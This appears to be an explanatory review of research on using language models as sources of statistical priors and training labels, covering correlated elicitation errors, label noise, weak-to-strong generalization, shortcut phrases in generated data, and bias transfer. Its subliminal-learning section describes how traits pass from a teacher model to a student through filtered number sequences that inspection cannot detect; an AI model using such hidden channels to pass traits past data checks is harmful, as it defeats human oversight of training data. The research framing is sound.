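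This was a demanding comparison, though, because it used whichever ordinary prior turned out best on each problem, which a researcher with twenty observations can't know in advance. On 14 of the 18 problems, the elicited priors predicted better than a zero-centred prior with a fixed, fairly wide spread. They are a reasonable replacement for that default, but a doubtful choice for somebody prepared to tune an ordinary prior to the data.

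The results apply to public, well-documented tables with four to ten named features and no more than 150 training examples. On real data, the "true" coefficients are themselves estimates from a regression on the full dataset.

### What the guesses contain

A model could produce a good prior for California or diabetes just by having memorised the many tutorials that analyse those datasets. The New York problem tests this with 1,434 house sales recorded between 20 May and 30 June 2026, well after Gemini's training cutoff. Gemini can't have memorised those sales, yet its priors still helped. It may have learned from earlier data that larger houses in Manhattan cost more, which was still true in 2026, but that is the kind of knowledge an elicited prior should capture.

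Like Claude, Gemini stopped guessing when it had no feature names, and it gave means at or near zero on all 28 problems tested. When the researchers then forbade zero as an answer, it gave a fixed pattern: the first coefficient was positive, the second usually negative, the third positive and the fourth negative, with sizes that shrank along the list. The signs were right about half the time, as expected by chance. A prior made of definite numbers with a plausible spread may therefore contain no knowledge, and a prompt that requires an answer makes this more likely.

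Zou and Liu also attached true descriptions to the wrong columns. In the New York data, with neutral column names, Gemini's guesses followed the descriptions in all twenty shufflings. One such prior was more than twice as far from the true coefficients as the original prior, and its predictions were 10% worse than those of the plain zero-centred prior. When the researchers kept meaningful column names and shuffled only the descriptions, the prior hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems, because the names gave the model enough information. The columns in the energy efficiency dataset are called X1 to X8, so the model had to rely on the descriptions, and in the worst case the shuffled prior raised the error by 53%. A mistake in a dataset's documentation can have the same effect.

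Three invented problems tested whether Gemini could work out a prior it had not read anywhere. They were based on known formulas, which covered the pressure drop in a pipe, the speed of a particle sinking in a fluid, and a firm's production cost. The prompt described the setting and the range of each variable but never gave the formula. Gemini got the sign right for every variable that mattered and gave exactly zero to every irrelevant one, but its estimates of the effects' sizes were less accurate. With twenty examples, the prior reduced the error by 5.4% and 7.2% on two of the problems and made no difference on the third. With fifty examples, it no longer had an advantage. This suggests that the models' judgements about which variables matter, and in which direction, are more reliable than their estimates of how much each one matters.

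### The same mistake twenty times

Averaging repeated guesses doesn't make them more accurate, because they share most of their error. Zou and Liu subtracted the true coefficients from each set of guesses and compared the resulting errors. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, reworded prompts and models from different companies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors always had the same pattern, with the same coefficients too high and the same ones too low.

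Rounding doesn't explain these correlations, even though the models round heavily. The 306 guesses took only 28 distinct values, and 98% were multiples of 0.05. Adding small random amounts to undo the rounding barely changed the correlations. A newer Gemini model made much more accurate guesses for California, but its errors still had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the other two models. The study did not compare two frontier models with each other.

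Much of the shared error comes from estimating a variable's effect without holding the regression's other variables fixed. Suppose houses with one more bedroom are on average 12 square metres larger, each square metre adds 3 thousand to the price, and an extra bedroom within the same floor area adds 14 thousand. Houses with one more bedroom then sell for 14 + 12 × 3 = 50 thousand more. Statisticians call the 50 thousand a marginal effect and the 14 thousand, which holds floor area fixed, a partial effect. If the regression also includes floor area, its coefficient for bedrooms should be 14, and a language model that answers 50 counts the extra space twice.

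On the California data, where the features are closely related, this confusion accounted for about 97% of the squared error in Gemini's guesses. Removing that part of the error reduced the correlations between different models' errors from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. The confusion can't fully explain these correlations, because in the test with random coefficients they remained just as strong after the same adjustment. On the diabetes data, the estimate of this effect was too unstable to support a conclusion.

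The same confusion may explain a result that surprised Riegler and Hellton. All three of their language models produced priors in which age had a much stronger association with heart disease than it had in the data. Their regression also included blood pressure, cholesterol and maximum heart rate, all of which change with age, so the coefficient for age would reflect only the association that remains after adjusting for those variables. They did not test this explanation.

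Zou and Liu gave Gemini the full table of correlations between features and asked for each feature's effect with the others held fixed. On the real California data, its guesses still followed the marginal effects almost as closely as before. Using algebra to convert the guesses into partial effects made predictions worse on all four problems where they tried it, probably because the conversion also magnifies the errors in the guesses.

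Even so, a marginal effect is useful. When the researchers centred the prior on marginal effects computed from each set of twenty training examples, the predictions were 7% to 13% worse than with the language model's guesses. Marginal effects computed from the complete datasets did better than the guesses on two problems, worse on one and the same on another. So the model's guesses are roughly as good as what a researcher could learn about each feature separately from a large dataset, and they require no data.

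The damage comes from counting repeated guesses as independent evidence. If the guesses are independent, it is correct to add their precisions (one over the variance), so twenty equal priors combine into one with a twentieth of the variance. If they all share the same error, adding more guesses shrinks the pooled prior's stated uncertainty but leaves its centre wrong. Zou and Liu prove that, for any fixed shared error, the chance that the pooled prior's interval contains the true value goes to zero as the number of guesses grows.

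In the earlier example, a guess that was off by 0.5, with a stated uncertainty of 0.5, reduced the squared error from 0.050 with the data alone to 0.042. Pooling twenty copies of that guess reduced the stated uncertainty to 0.11 and raised the squared error to 0.162, more than three times the error with the data alone. With real draws from Gemini, the share of true diabetes coefficients inside the pooled prior's 90% intervals fell from 76% with one draw to 10% with twenty. On California, it fell from 42% to zero.

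A safer method averages the centres and the stated variances, then adds the variance between the centres, so the combined prior is never narrower than a typical single prior. The method doesn't move the centre closer to the truth, but asking the language model a few times can still protect against an unlucky draw. On some problems, a single draw had the right pattern but the wrong sizes, and raised the error by up to 80%.

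Some published methods combine priors from several models or agents. Huang (2025), in *LLM-Prior*, recommends raising each distribution to a power, with the powers adding up to one, and multiplying the results. Twenty identical priors then combine into the same prior rather than a narrower one, which avoids false precision. The method also gives the same answer whether the agents combine their priors before or after seeing the data. The demonstration used two agents whose prompts hinted at opposite biases in a coin, so their errors could offset each other. If the models all make the same mistake, no choice of powers will cancel it.

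Narrowing a prior can sometimes help. On the diabetes data, where Claude's guesses were fairly close, treating its three draws as independent gave better predictions than the safer method did. But the draws agree just as strongly when they are wrong, so a researcher can't tell from their agreement whether they are accurate.

### Letting the data decide how much to trust the guess

Zou and Liu tested three ways of using the observations to limit the harm. All three keep the model's guesses but either ignore or check its confidence.

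One is to set the prior's width from the data. When the features are unrelated, the rule is simple:

t² = (average squared gap between the data's estimates and the guesses) − s²/n

If the result is negative, t² is zero. Noise would make the data's estimates differ from even a perfect guess, with an expected squared difference of s²/n. Anything beyond that must come from errors in the guesses. In the running example, s²/n is 0.05. If every guess is off by 0.5, the average squared gap should be about 0.30. The rule then gives t² = 0.25, or t = 0.5, which is the best possible width. With only a few coefficients, the average squared gap is uncertain, so the rule sometimes makes the width too narrow or too wide.

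This reduced accuracy slightly where the guesses were good, by between 0.5% and 2.5% on three of the main problems, but made the losses much smaller where the guesses were bad. The harm fell from 17.5% to 4.3% on the air quality data, and from 57% to 2% on the pollen data. The measured harm also depends on which prior the elicited one is compared with. In the random-coefficient test, the ordinary prior happened to suit the coefficients almost perfectly. Compared with a wider prior, the elicited prior still did harm with its own widths, but did none with a width set by the data.

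Predictions improved, but the regression's intervals understated the uncertainty about the coefficients. With twenty training examples and the prior's width set by the data, the 90% intervals contained between 33% and 71% of the true coefficients, compared with 90% to 94% under the plain zero-centred prior. A researcher who wants to report how much a bedroom adds to the price, as well as predict prices, should not rely on those narrower intervals.

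A hard gate accepts or rejects the elicited prior as a whole. It accepts the prior if the guesses are closer than zero to the estimates from the data, and otherwise uses the plain prior. This worked well in the random-coefficient test, where it rejected the misleading prior about nine times in ten, but it made both kinds of mistake on new problems. On the air quality data it accepted the elicited prior every time, even though that prior made predictions 9% worse than the plain one. The true coefficients there are large, so even a poor guess is closer to them than zero is. On a simulated dataset about throat cancer it rejected the elicited prior almost every time, though accepting it would have cut the error by more than 12%.

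The most dependable remedy was a mixture of the elicited prior and a vague one, each weighted by how well it accounts for the observations. If the two start with equal weight and the observations are three times as probable under the elicited prior, that prior ends up with 75% of the weight. The mixture reduced the harm in the random-coefficient test to under 2%, and it kept about 90% of the benefit on the diabetes and New York data. On the external problems, its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best policy. The other policies were to use the elicited prior always, never or through the gate, and the gate's error was at worst 13.9% above the best. This comparison leaves out the tuned ordinary priors, which sometimes did better than all of these policies.

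No remedy was completely harmless with twenty observations. In the random-coefficient test, the mixture still gave the misleading prior about 54% of the weight, because it was hard to distinguish from the vague prior with so little data.

### When the data has the same bias

All these remedies check the guesses against the observations, so they work only if the observations are unbiased. Zou and Liu warn that a prior with the same bias as the data will pass the checks. Suppose managers at a firm have rated women's work half a point too low, and an analyst uses those ratings to estimate how an employee's sex affects performance. The true effect is zero, but the estimate from the ratings is about −0.5. If a language model has learned the same stereotype and also guesses −0.5, the gap between guess and data is close to zero. The width rule then makes the prior very narrow, the gate accepts it,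 and the mixture gives it more weight. The regression estimate is still −0.5, but with less uncertainty than it would have without the language model.

More ratings from the same managers wouldn't help, because the value they approach is itself wrong. In the formula, d is the distance between the guess and that wrong value. Hiding the feature names doesn't reveal the bias either, since it stops the model from using anything it learned about the feature, fair or unfair.

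In 2022, Choi and colleagues warned that harms could pass directly from a pretrained model into the algorithm that learns from it, and advised screening the pretrained model's answers about sensitive attributes. Zou and Liu go further, advising against elicited priors for any coefficient whose sign or size matters for fairness unless an expert in the field has examined the model's reasons. Their prompt records only one sentence of reasoning per feature, and they did not score those sentences. A model's stated reasons can also leave out what influenced its estimate, as happened when Claude estimated the spots on giraffes.

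## Which labelling errors does a trained model copy?

A classifier trained only on a language model's labels, known as the student, has no observations to correct them. It can still end up more accurate than the language model. The student has to fit thousands of labels using patterns it can recognise, so it tends to copy errors that follow such patterns but not other errors.

### The same accuracy, two different students

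Suppose a language model labels posts as hateful or harmless, and gives the wrong label at a constant rate e, whatever the post contains. Let p be the probability that a certain kind of post really is hateful. The model labels it hateful either correctly, with probability (1 − e)p, or by mistake, with probability e(1 − p):

probability of the label "hateful" = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

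This is the two-label case of the general formula in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022). If e is below one half, the result rises with p and equals 0.5 when p = 0.5, so no kind of post crosses 50%. A student that learns these altered probabilities perfectly will therefore make the same decisions at the 50% threshold as one trained on correct labels.

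The errors still pull the student's probabilities towards 50%. At an error rate e of 10%, a true probability of 95% becomes 86% and one of 100% becomes 90%, so a platform that removes only posts scoring above 90% would remove nothing. Because the probabilities are closer to 50%, the student also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

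Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 posts, each plainly hateful or plainly harmless, and gets 1,000 wrong. The table compares errors spread evenly over all the posts with errors confined to the 1,800 harmless posts in one dialect.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors all in one dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong labels among the 1,800 harmless dialect posts | about 180 (10%) | 1,000 (56%) |
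| Student's decision on those posts | harmless | hateful |
| Student's accuracy | close to 100% | 82% |

If nothing in the text distinguishes the 1,000 mislabelled dialect posts from the other 800, the student fits the labels best by calling all 1,800 hateful. It then makes the supervisor's frequent error every time, so it is less accurate than the supervisor on these posts.

If the 1,000 errors had been spread across 2,500 harmless dialect posts, only 40% of those posts would have had the wrong label, and the student would have classified them as harmless. For this reason, *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) assumes an error rate below one half for every individual case, not just on average. But the student would still give each of those posts a 40% chance of being hateful, so a platform that sends every post with a chance above 30% to a moderator would send all of them.

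*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) uses a weaker condition, that the error rates for hateful and harmless posts of the same kind add up to less than one. The labels then still carry some information. The dialect example meets this condition, since the student would score harmless dialect posts at 56% and hateful ones near 100%. A higher threshold for that dialect would separate the two, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

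Language models make more labelling errors on some classes than on others. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared labels from Llama 3 70B with labels containing artificial random errors at a similar overall rate. Llama's accuracy varied more between classes, and its mistakes reflected relationships between them. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), two common ways of cleaning labels, discarding low-confidence ones and combining several annotations of each text, closed only 60% to 75% of the gap with classifiers trained on reference labels. Neither method can remove a mistake that the language model makes confidently every time.

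### How students came to beat their supervisors

The best-known evidence that a student can do better than its supervisor comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on the result. They also trained the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure was

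performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the large model. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%, a poor result for the kind of training that produces reward models.

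Burns and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which the large student model had already learned most of what it needed, so the labels only had to show it which task to perform. But the students also copied mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must give the same wrong answer in at least 10% of cases.

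Students copied more of their supervisor's errors as training went on. When the student was much more capable than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same sequence in a mathematical analysis of a small neural network. With plenty of data, the network corrected wrong labels early in training, but training it for too long could then make it worse.

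One remedy rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It had little effect or made results worse when the two models were close in size. The method replaces some of the supervisor's judgement with the student's, so it depends on the student being right where they differ.

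Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Future models will probably have learned from pretraining how people think, including the mistakes they make, so human errors may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's.

A student can also improve on its supervisor without any extra knowledge if the supervisor has learned chance patterns from its own training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, show that in linear regression the student can filter out this kind of noise. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. They found that a student that shrank the supervisor's coefficients further could beat it only if the supervisor had shrunk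 them too little. Otherwise, the extra shrinkage only added to the error.

### What disagreement reveals about the gain

Burns and colleagues noticed that students gained more when they disagreed more with their supervisors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

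All three quantities are average squared differences, and the disagreement is measured after training. The proof uses a triangle whose corners are the supervisor's predictions, the student's predictions and the truth. Training moves the student to the closest point to the supervisor that it can reach. If the truth is also within its reach, the angle at the student's corner is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

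This requires that any blend of two functions the student can learn is also a function it can learn, which holds when training changes only the network's last layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to the error measure normally used to train classifiers.

The theorem applies to the dialect example, although the student made worse decisions than its supervisor. The student gives each of the 1,800 harmless dialect posts a score of 0.56, when the true value is 0. Averaged over all 10,000 posts, its squared error is 0.056, compared with the supervisor's 0.100. Their disagreement is 0.044, so the student's error is lower by exactly the amount the theorem predicts. But 0.56 is above the threshold, so the student's accuracy is only 82%, compared with the supervisor's 90%, which shows that a guarantee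 about squared error doesn't ensure better yes-or-no decisions for the people subject to them.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) proved a version that needs neither of Charikar and colleagues' assumptions about what the student can learn. It holds on average over training runs and adds a leftover term to the right-hand side. If a student disagrees with its supervisor only because it has learned badly, this term cancels the apparent gain. The term is zero if the student's predictions match the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. Xu and colleagues suggest approximating this average by training on the combined output of several supervisors.

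### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

A supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well its student will perform if the student filters out some errors and keeps others. Suppose a student estimates house prices from the floor area and whether there is a garage, but the house number is not among its inputs. Three supervisors make errors of a fixed size, measured in thousands. The garage error makes estimates too high for the half of houses that have a garage and too low for the rest. The house-number error makes them too high for odd-numbered houses and too low for even-numbered ones.

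| Supervisor | Garage error | House-number error | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The house-number error is effectively random for the student and averages out, but the student learns the garage error as part of its pricing rule. A produces the best student even though C is by far the most accurate supervisor.

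Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out this idea for linear models. In the simplest case, the student's error is the error it would make even with correct labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. Their example has two versions, which differ only in whether the supervisors' large error lies in a direction that the student can represent. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both versions, but the student's is 6 if it can represent that direction and 3 if it can't. The student with an error of 6 does worse than its supervisors because it also can't represent the whole truth.

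Li and Cai prove that no amount of unlabelled data can determine which supervisor to use. They describe two possible ground truths that are consistent with the same supervisors' labels and the same trained students. Training a student on a certain supervisor's labels raises the error by 1 under one truth and lowers it by 3 under the other. Only correct labels can distinguish the two. The number of correct labels needed depends on how many differences between the trained students remain unresolved, not on how many features the student has. The number of unresolved differences is at most one less than the number of supervisors.

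All their experiments are simulations. In a group of supervisors they constructed, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in certain directions.

Another simulation measured how many correct labels a developer would need to tell whether the student would beat each supervisor, with a 10% chance of getting any of them wrong. If checking one supervisor gave the answer for all of them, about 100 to 110 labels were enough, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. If each supervisor had to be checked separately, the developer needed 175 labels for 2 supervisors and 749 for 256.

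Li and Cai do not establish how often accuracy and value diverge with real supervisors. Their theory also assumes that the student's features stay fixed, whereas training a language model usually changes them. However, they cite earlier evidence that a student's gains depend on how much its strengths complement the supervisor's, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

### Correct labels on text with shortcuts

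Language models often write the training examples as well as the labels. A model trained on this data can then learn a bad rule even when nearly all the labels are right.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, recreated part of a well-known dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier decides whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For the original dataset, crowdworkers read an image caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Proebsting and Poliak gave the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all now old models, and obtained about 134,000 training pairs from each.

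They then trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. The task can't be done as intended without the premise, and guessing gives about 33% accuracy. The classifiers reached 72% on the crowdworkers' sentences and 86% to 96% on the language models' sentences, because both sets contained clues to the label.

The models reused a few phrases. To contradict a caption, GPT-4 often wrote that people were "swimming in a pool", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated. When one of its sentences contained "swimming", the label was "contradiction" 92% of the time. Mistral more often wrote that people were sitting on a bench. A simple classifier using only ten words as clues could correctly label more than 60% of the sentences from any of the three models.

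Checking the labels would not have revealed this. Proebsting and Poliak read 300 pairs from each dataset and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of the crowdworkers'. Testing the classifier on more sentences from the same language model would also be misleading, because the phrases recur there and a classifier that relies on them would score well. Another language model's sentences aren't a clean test either, because classifiers trained on one model's output did much better on the other models' sentences than on the crowdworkers'.

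The experiment shows that shortcuts were available, but not that a classifier given both sentences would rely on them. Proebsting and Poliak also used the models' raw output, while most published datasets of this kind go through some filtering.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The repeated phrases are at least visible to anyone who counts words. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer that leaves no such trace, and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment, which works like this:

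1. Give a language model a trait, for example with an instruction that it loves owls.
2. Ask it for something unrelated, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. Discard any output that refers to the trait or isn't in the right format.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model on what is left.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student, trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

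A student model often acquires its teacher's preference. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested this with politicians, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A student trained on 10,000 number sequences from a model told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

The effect varies with the animal, the type of data and the model. Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from models that were meant to favour those animals. Sequences of chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did, and Ministral 8B hardly changed.

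Skills can pass from supervisor to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a supervisor to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 60%.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when supervisor and student started from the same base model, and they offered a mathematical explanation. Giving a model a trait changes its weights, which slightly shifts everything it writes, including lists of numbers. A student that starts from the same weights can reproduce those shifts by changing in roughly the same direction, so it also moves towards the trait. In a student with different weights, the same shifts need not be connected with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument and adds that it would explain why shuffling the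 numbers or paraphrasing text destroys the signal.

Later evidence shows that a shared base model makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences, mostly with very small models. They counted how often a student showed a stronger preference for the supervisor's favourite animal than every control student did.

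| Supervisor and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after so much training that the student's general language ability had declined. Choosing a supervisor from another model family should therefore reduce the risk considerably when the training data is meaningless, like lists of numbers. It may help less with ordinary prose, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed from one family to another through filtered text.

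Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights.

Someone reading the training data can miss the transfer because no single example contains anything wrong. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the panda-loving model's numbers from the control's. Given one sequence from each, it would correctly identify the panda-loving model's about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The student can still learn from such a small difference because it recurs across thousands of examples.

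In some models, part of the transfer comes from how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the supervisor's sequences with random numbers that kept only the original frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the smallest Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect in larger chat models, which suggests that the order of the numbers matters in those models.

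Filtering the text is even less useful when the student learns from the supervisor's probabilities. In this increasingly common method, the student writes the text and the supervisor supplies only its probability for each possible next word. Tang and colleagues removed mentions of the supervisor's preferred animal from the text, but the preference still passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. When they also excluded animal names from the probabilities, the transfer fell sharply, though some remained when both models came from the same base model.

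## Do stereotypes in a pretrained model reach the systems built on it?

A pretrained model may have stereotypes, which worries developers who want to adapt it to sort job applications or moderate comments. The bias transfer hypothesis is that these stereotypes reappear in the adapted system and do harm there. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, but their results mostly went against it. Later work on prompting supports it.

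### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on examples of one task. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model trained to fill in missing words, on two tasks. One was predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The other was detecting toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

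They measured bias before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, they checked which pronoun RoBERTa favoured in sentences like "she is a surgeon", and how negative its words were when it completed sentences about groups such as Muslims or gay people. Afterwards, they compared how often the first classifier recognised surgeons whose biographies had used "she" and those whose biographies had used "he". They also measured how often the second classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned a particular group.

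To test whether bias in the pretrained model caused bias in the classifiers, they altered RoBERTa and repeated the fine-tuning. They subtracted the gender direction from its representations of words, added random noise to its weights, or skipped pretraining. The classifiers' biases hardly changed. However strongly they applied the debiasing, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a "he" surgeon as a "she" surgeon. Across the 28 occupations, the biases of the classifier without pretraining had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary classifier. The correlation for toxic comments was 0.64, but that comparison is less informative because the classifier without pretraining was only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for the ordinary one.

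Most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. Occupations with a 10% higher share of "she" biographies had a 6.5% higher ratio between the two recognition rates. A reduction in RoBERTa's own bias as large as the one debiasing had produced for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio. RoBERTa's associations mattered more for toxic comments, but still less than the fine-tuning data did.

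Pretraining made a clear difference when Steed and colleagues removed from the fine-tuning data every comment that mentioned one of the groups. A classifier without pretraining lost its old pattern of bias, but the pretrained one kept it almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.93). Their model rated a text consisting only of the word "gay" as toxic, probably because the word appeared so often as an insult in RoBERTa's pretraining data.

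Giving each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data had almost no effect on the bias, because the biographies still described men and women differently. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, got the same result with BERT, a similar model. They then deleted the 75 words that BERT represented most like "he" or "she", which reduced the bias for every occupation.

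Some researchers have had more success with changes made before fine-tuning. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes training a model to reduce bias on one classification task, then fine-tuning it on another without further steps to limit bias. Steed and colleagues cite this as evidence that the first stage can reduce bias in later tasks. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases in image models can survive fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain them.

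### Adapting a model with a prompt

Many developers never fine-tune a model and only describe the task in a prompt. Researchers usually get labels or priors from a supervisor model the same way. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested whether stereotypes persist after this kind of adaptation in Mistral 7B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Llama 3.

Their main test has 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. In "The carpenter called the nurse and asked him for a bandage", the pronoun can only mean the nurse. In "The carpenter thanked the nurse because she had come early", it could mean either. The model has to say whom the pronoun refers to, and its bias for an occupation is

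bias = how often it picks the occupation with a male pronoun − how often with a female pronoun

Sivakumar and colleagues scored how much more often a model picks an occupation when the pronoun is male. A score of 40 points for carpenters means that the model picks "carpenter" 40 points more often. They calculated the scores first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, and again after turning each sentence into a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. On a second dataset, with questions about other groups, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

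They also tried prompts designed to reduce bias. The table shows the average size of the bias across occupations, regardless of its direction, for the smaller Llama 3. One row comes from an earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), which also tested a prompt telling the model to embrace misogyny.

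| Prompt | Average bias (points) | Correlation with bias before prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| Promote gender equality | 25.8 | 0.96 |
| Embrace misogyny | 32.8 | 0.97 |
| Explain possible stereotypes, then answer | 29.0 | 0.97 |
| Answer with neutral placeholders first | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| "Most flutists are men", and similar reversals | 9.3 | −0.47 |

Asking for equality barely helped, and asking the model to explain stereotypes made the bias slightly worse. Neutral placeholders worked well in this model, but in the other three the correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.95. Statements that reversed the usual stereotypes greatly reduced the average bias, although the negative correlation means the model tended to reverse the stereotypes. A stronger version, using "all" instead of "most", left a bias of 18 points and had little effect on Falcon's correlation.

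### What a correlation between two bias scores can show

A correlation measures whether the pattern of bias across occupations stays the same, and it ignores the size of the bias. Suppose a model's scores are 40 for carpenters, 20 for drivers, −20 for librarians and −40 for nurses. If a prompt reduces them to 4, 2, −2 and −4, the correlation between the old and new scores is exactly 1, even though the bias has fallen by 90%. With a plain multiple-choice prompt, the larger Llama 3's average bias fell from 22 points to 10, while the correlation was 0.94. In the table, instructions to be fair and to be misogynistic gave almost the same correlation but quite different amounts of bias.

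A correlation doesn't show what caused the bias. In Steed and colleagues' experiments, RoBERTa's bias correlated with the occupation classifier's (0.43) and the toxicity classifier's (0.59), but changing RoBERTa hardly changed the classifiers' bias. The web pages used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning came from the same culture, so they contained many of the same stereotypes.

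A strong correlation is not surprising with prompting, because the same weights produce both scores from the same sentences. To test causation, researchers would have to remove a stereotype from the weights and prompt the model again. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, but they took a small step toward such a test. They removed some of the bias by adjusting the attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between words) that behaved most differently between the two measurements.

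A weak correlation is not proof that nothing transferred. Many earlier studies used unrelated measures before and after adaptation, such as distances between word representations and a classifier's error rates. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Reliability here means how strongly a measure correlates with a repeat of itself. If both measures have a reliability of 0.5, even perfect transfer would appear as a correlation of 0.5. Using one measure throughout, as Sivakumar and colleagues did, avoids comparing different things.

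### Why both results can be right

Fine-tuning gave RoBERTa hundreds of thousands of examples of the task, and it learned the stereotypes in them regardless of what it had learned in pretraining. A multiple-choice prompt supplies almost no evidence about carpenters and nurses, so the model has to rely on pretraining. The fine-tuned toxicity classifier also relied on pretraining when its fine-tuning data contained no comments about a group. Elicited priors similarly have the most influence when data is scarce.

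Two of Sivakumar and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. When they added a hundred examples that contradicted the stereotypes to the prompt, with more from the occupations where bias was greatest, the smaller Llama's average bias fell from 28 points to 15. On unambiguous sentences, the bias often reversed. They also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The pattern of bias hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't automatically replace a stereotype, because the examples have to be relevant to it.

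However, no experiment has isolated this cause. RoBERTa is far smaller than the models in the prompting study, and it learned by filling in blanks, while they learned by predicting the next word. The tasks and bias measures also differed.

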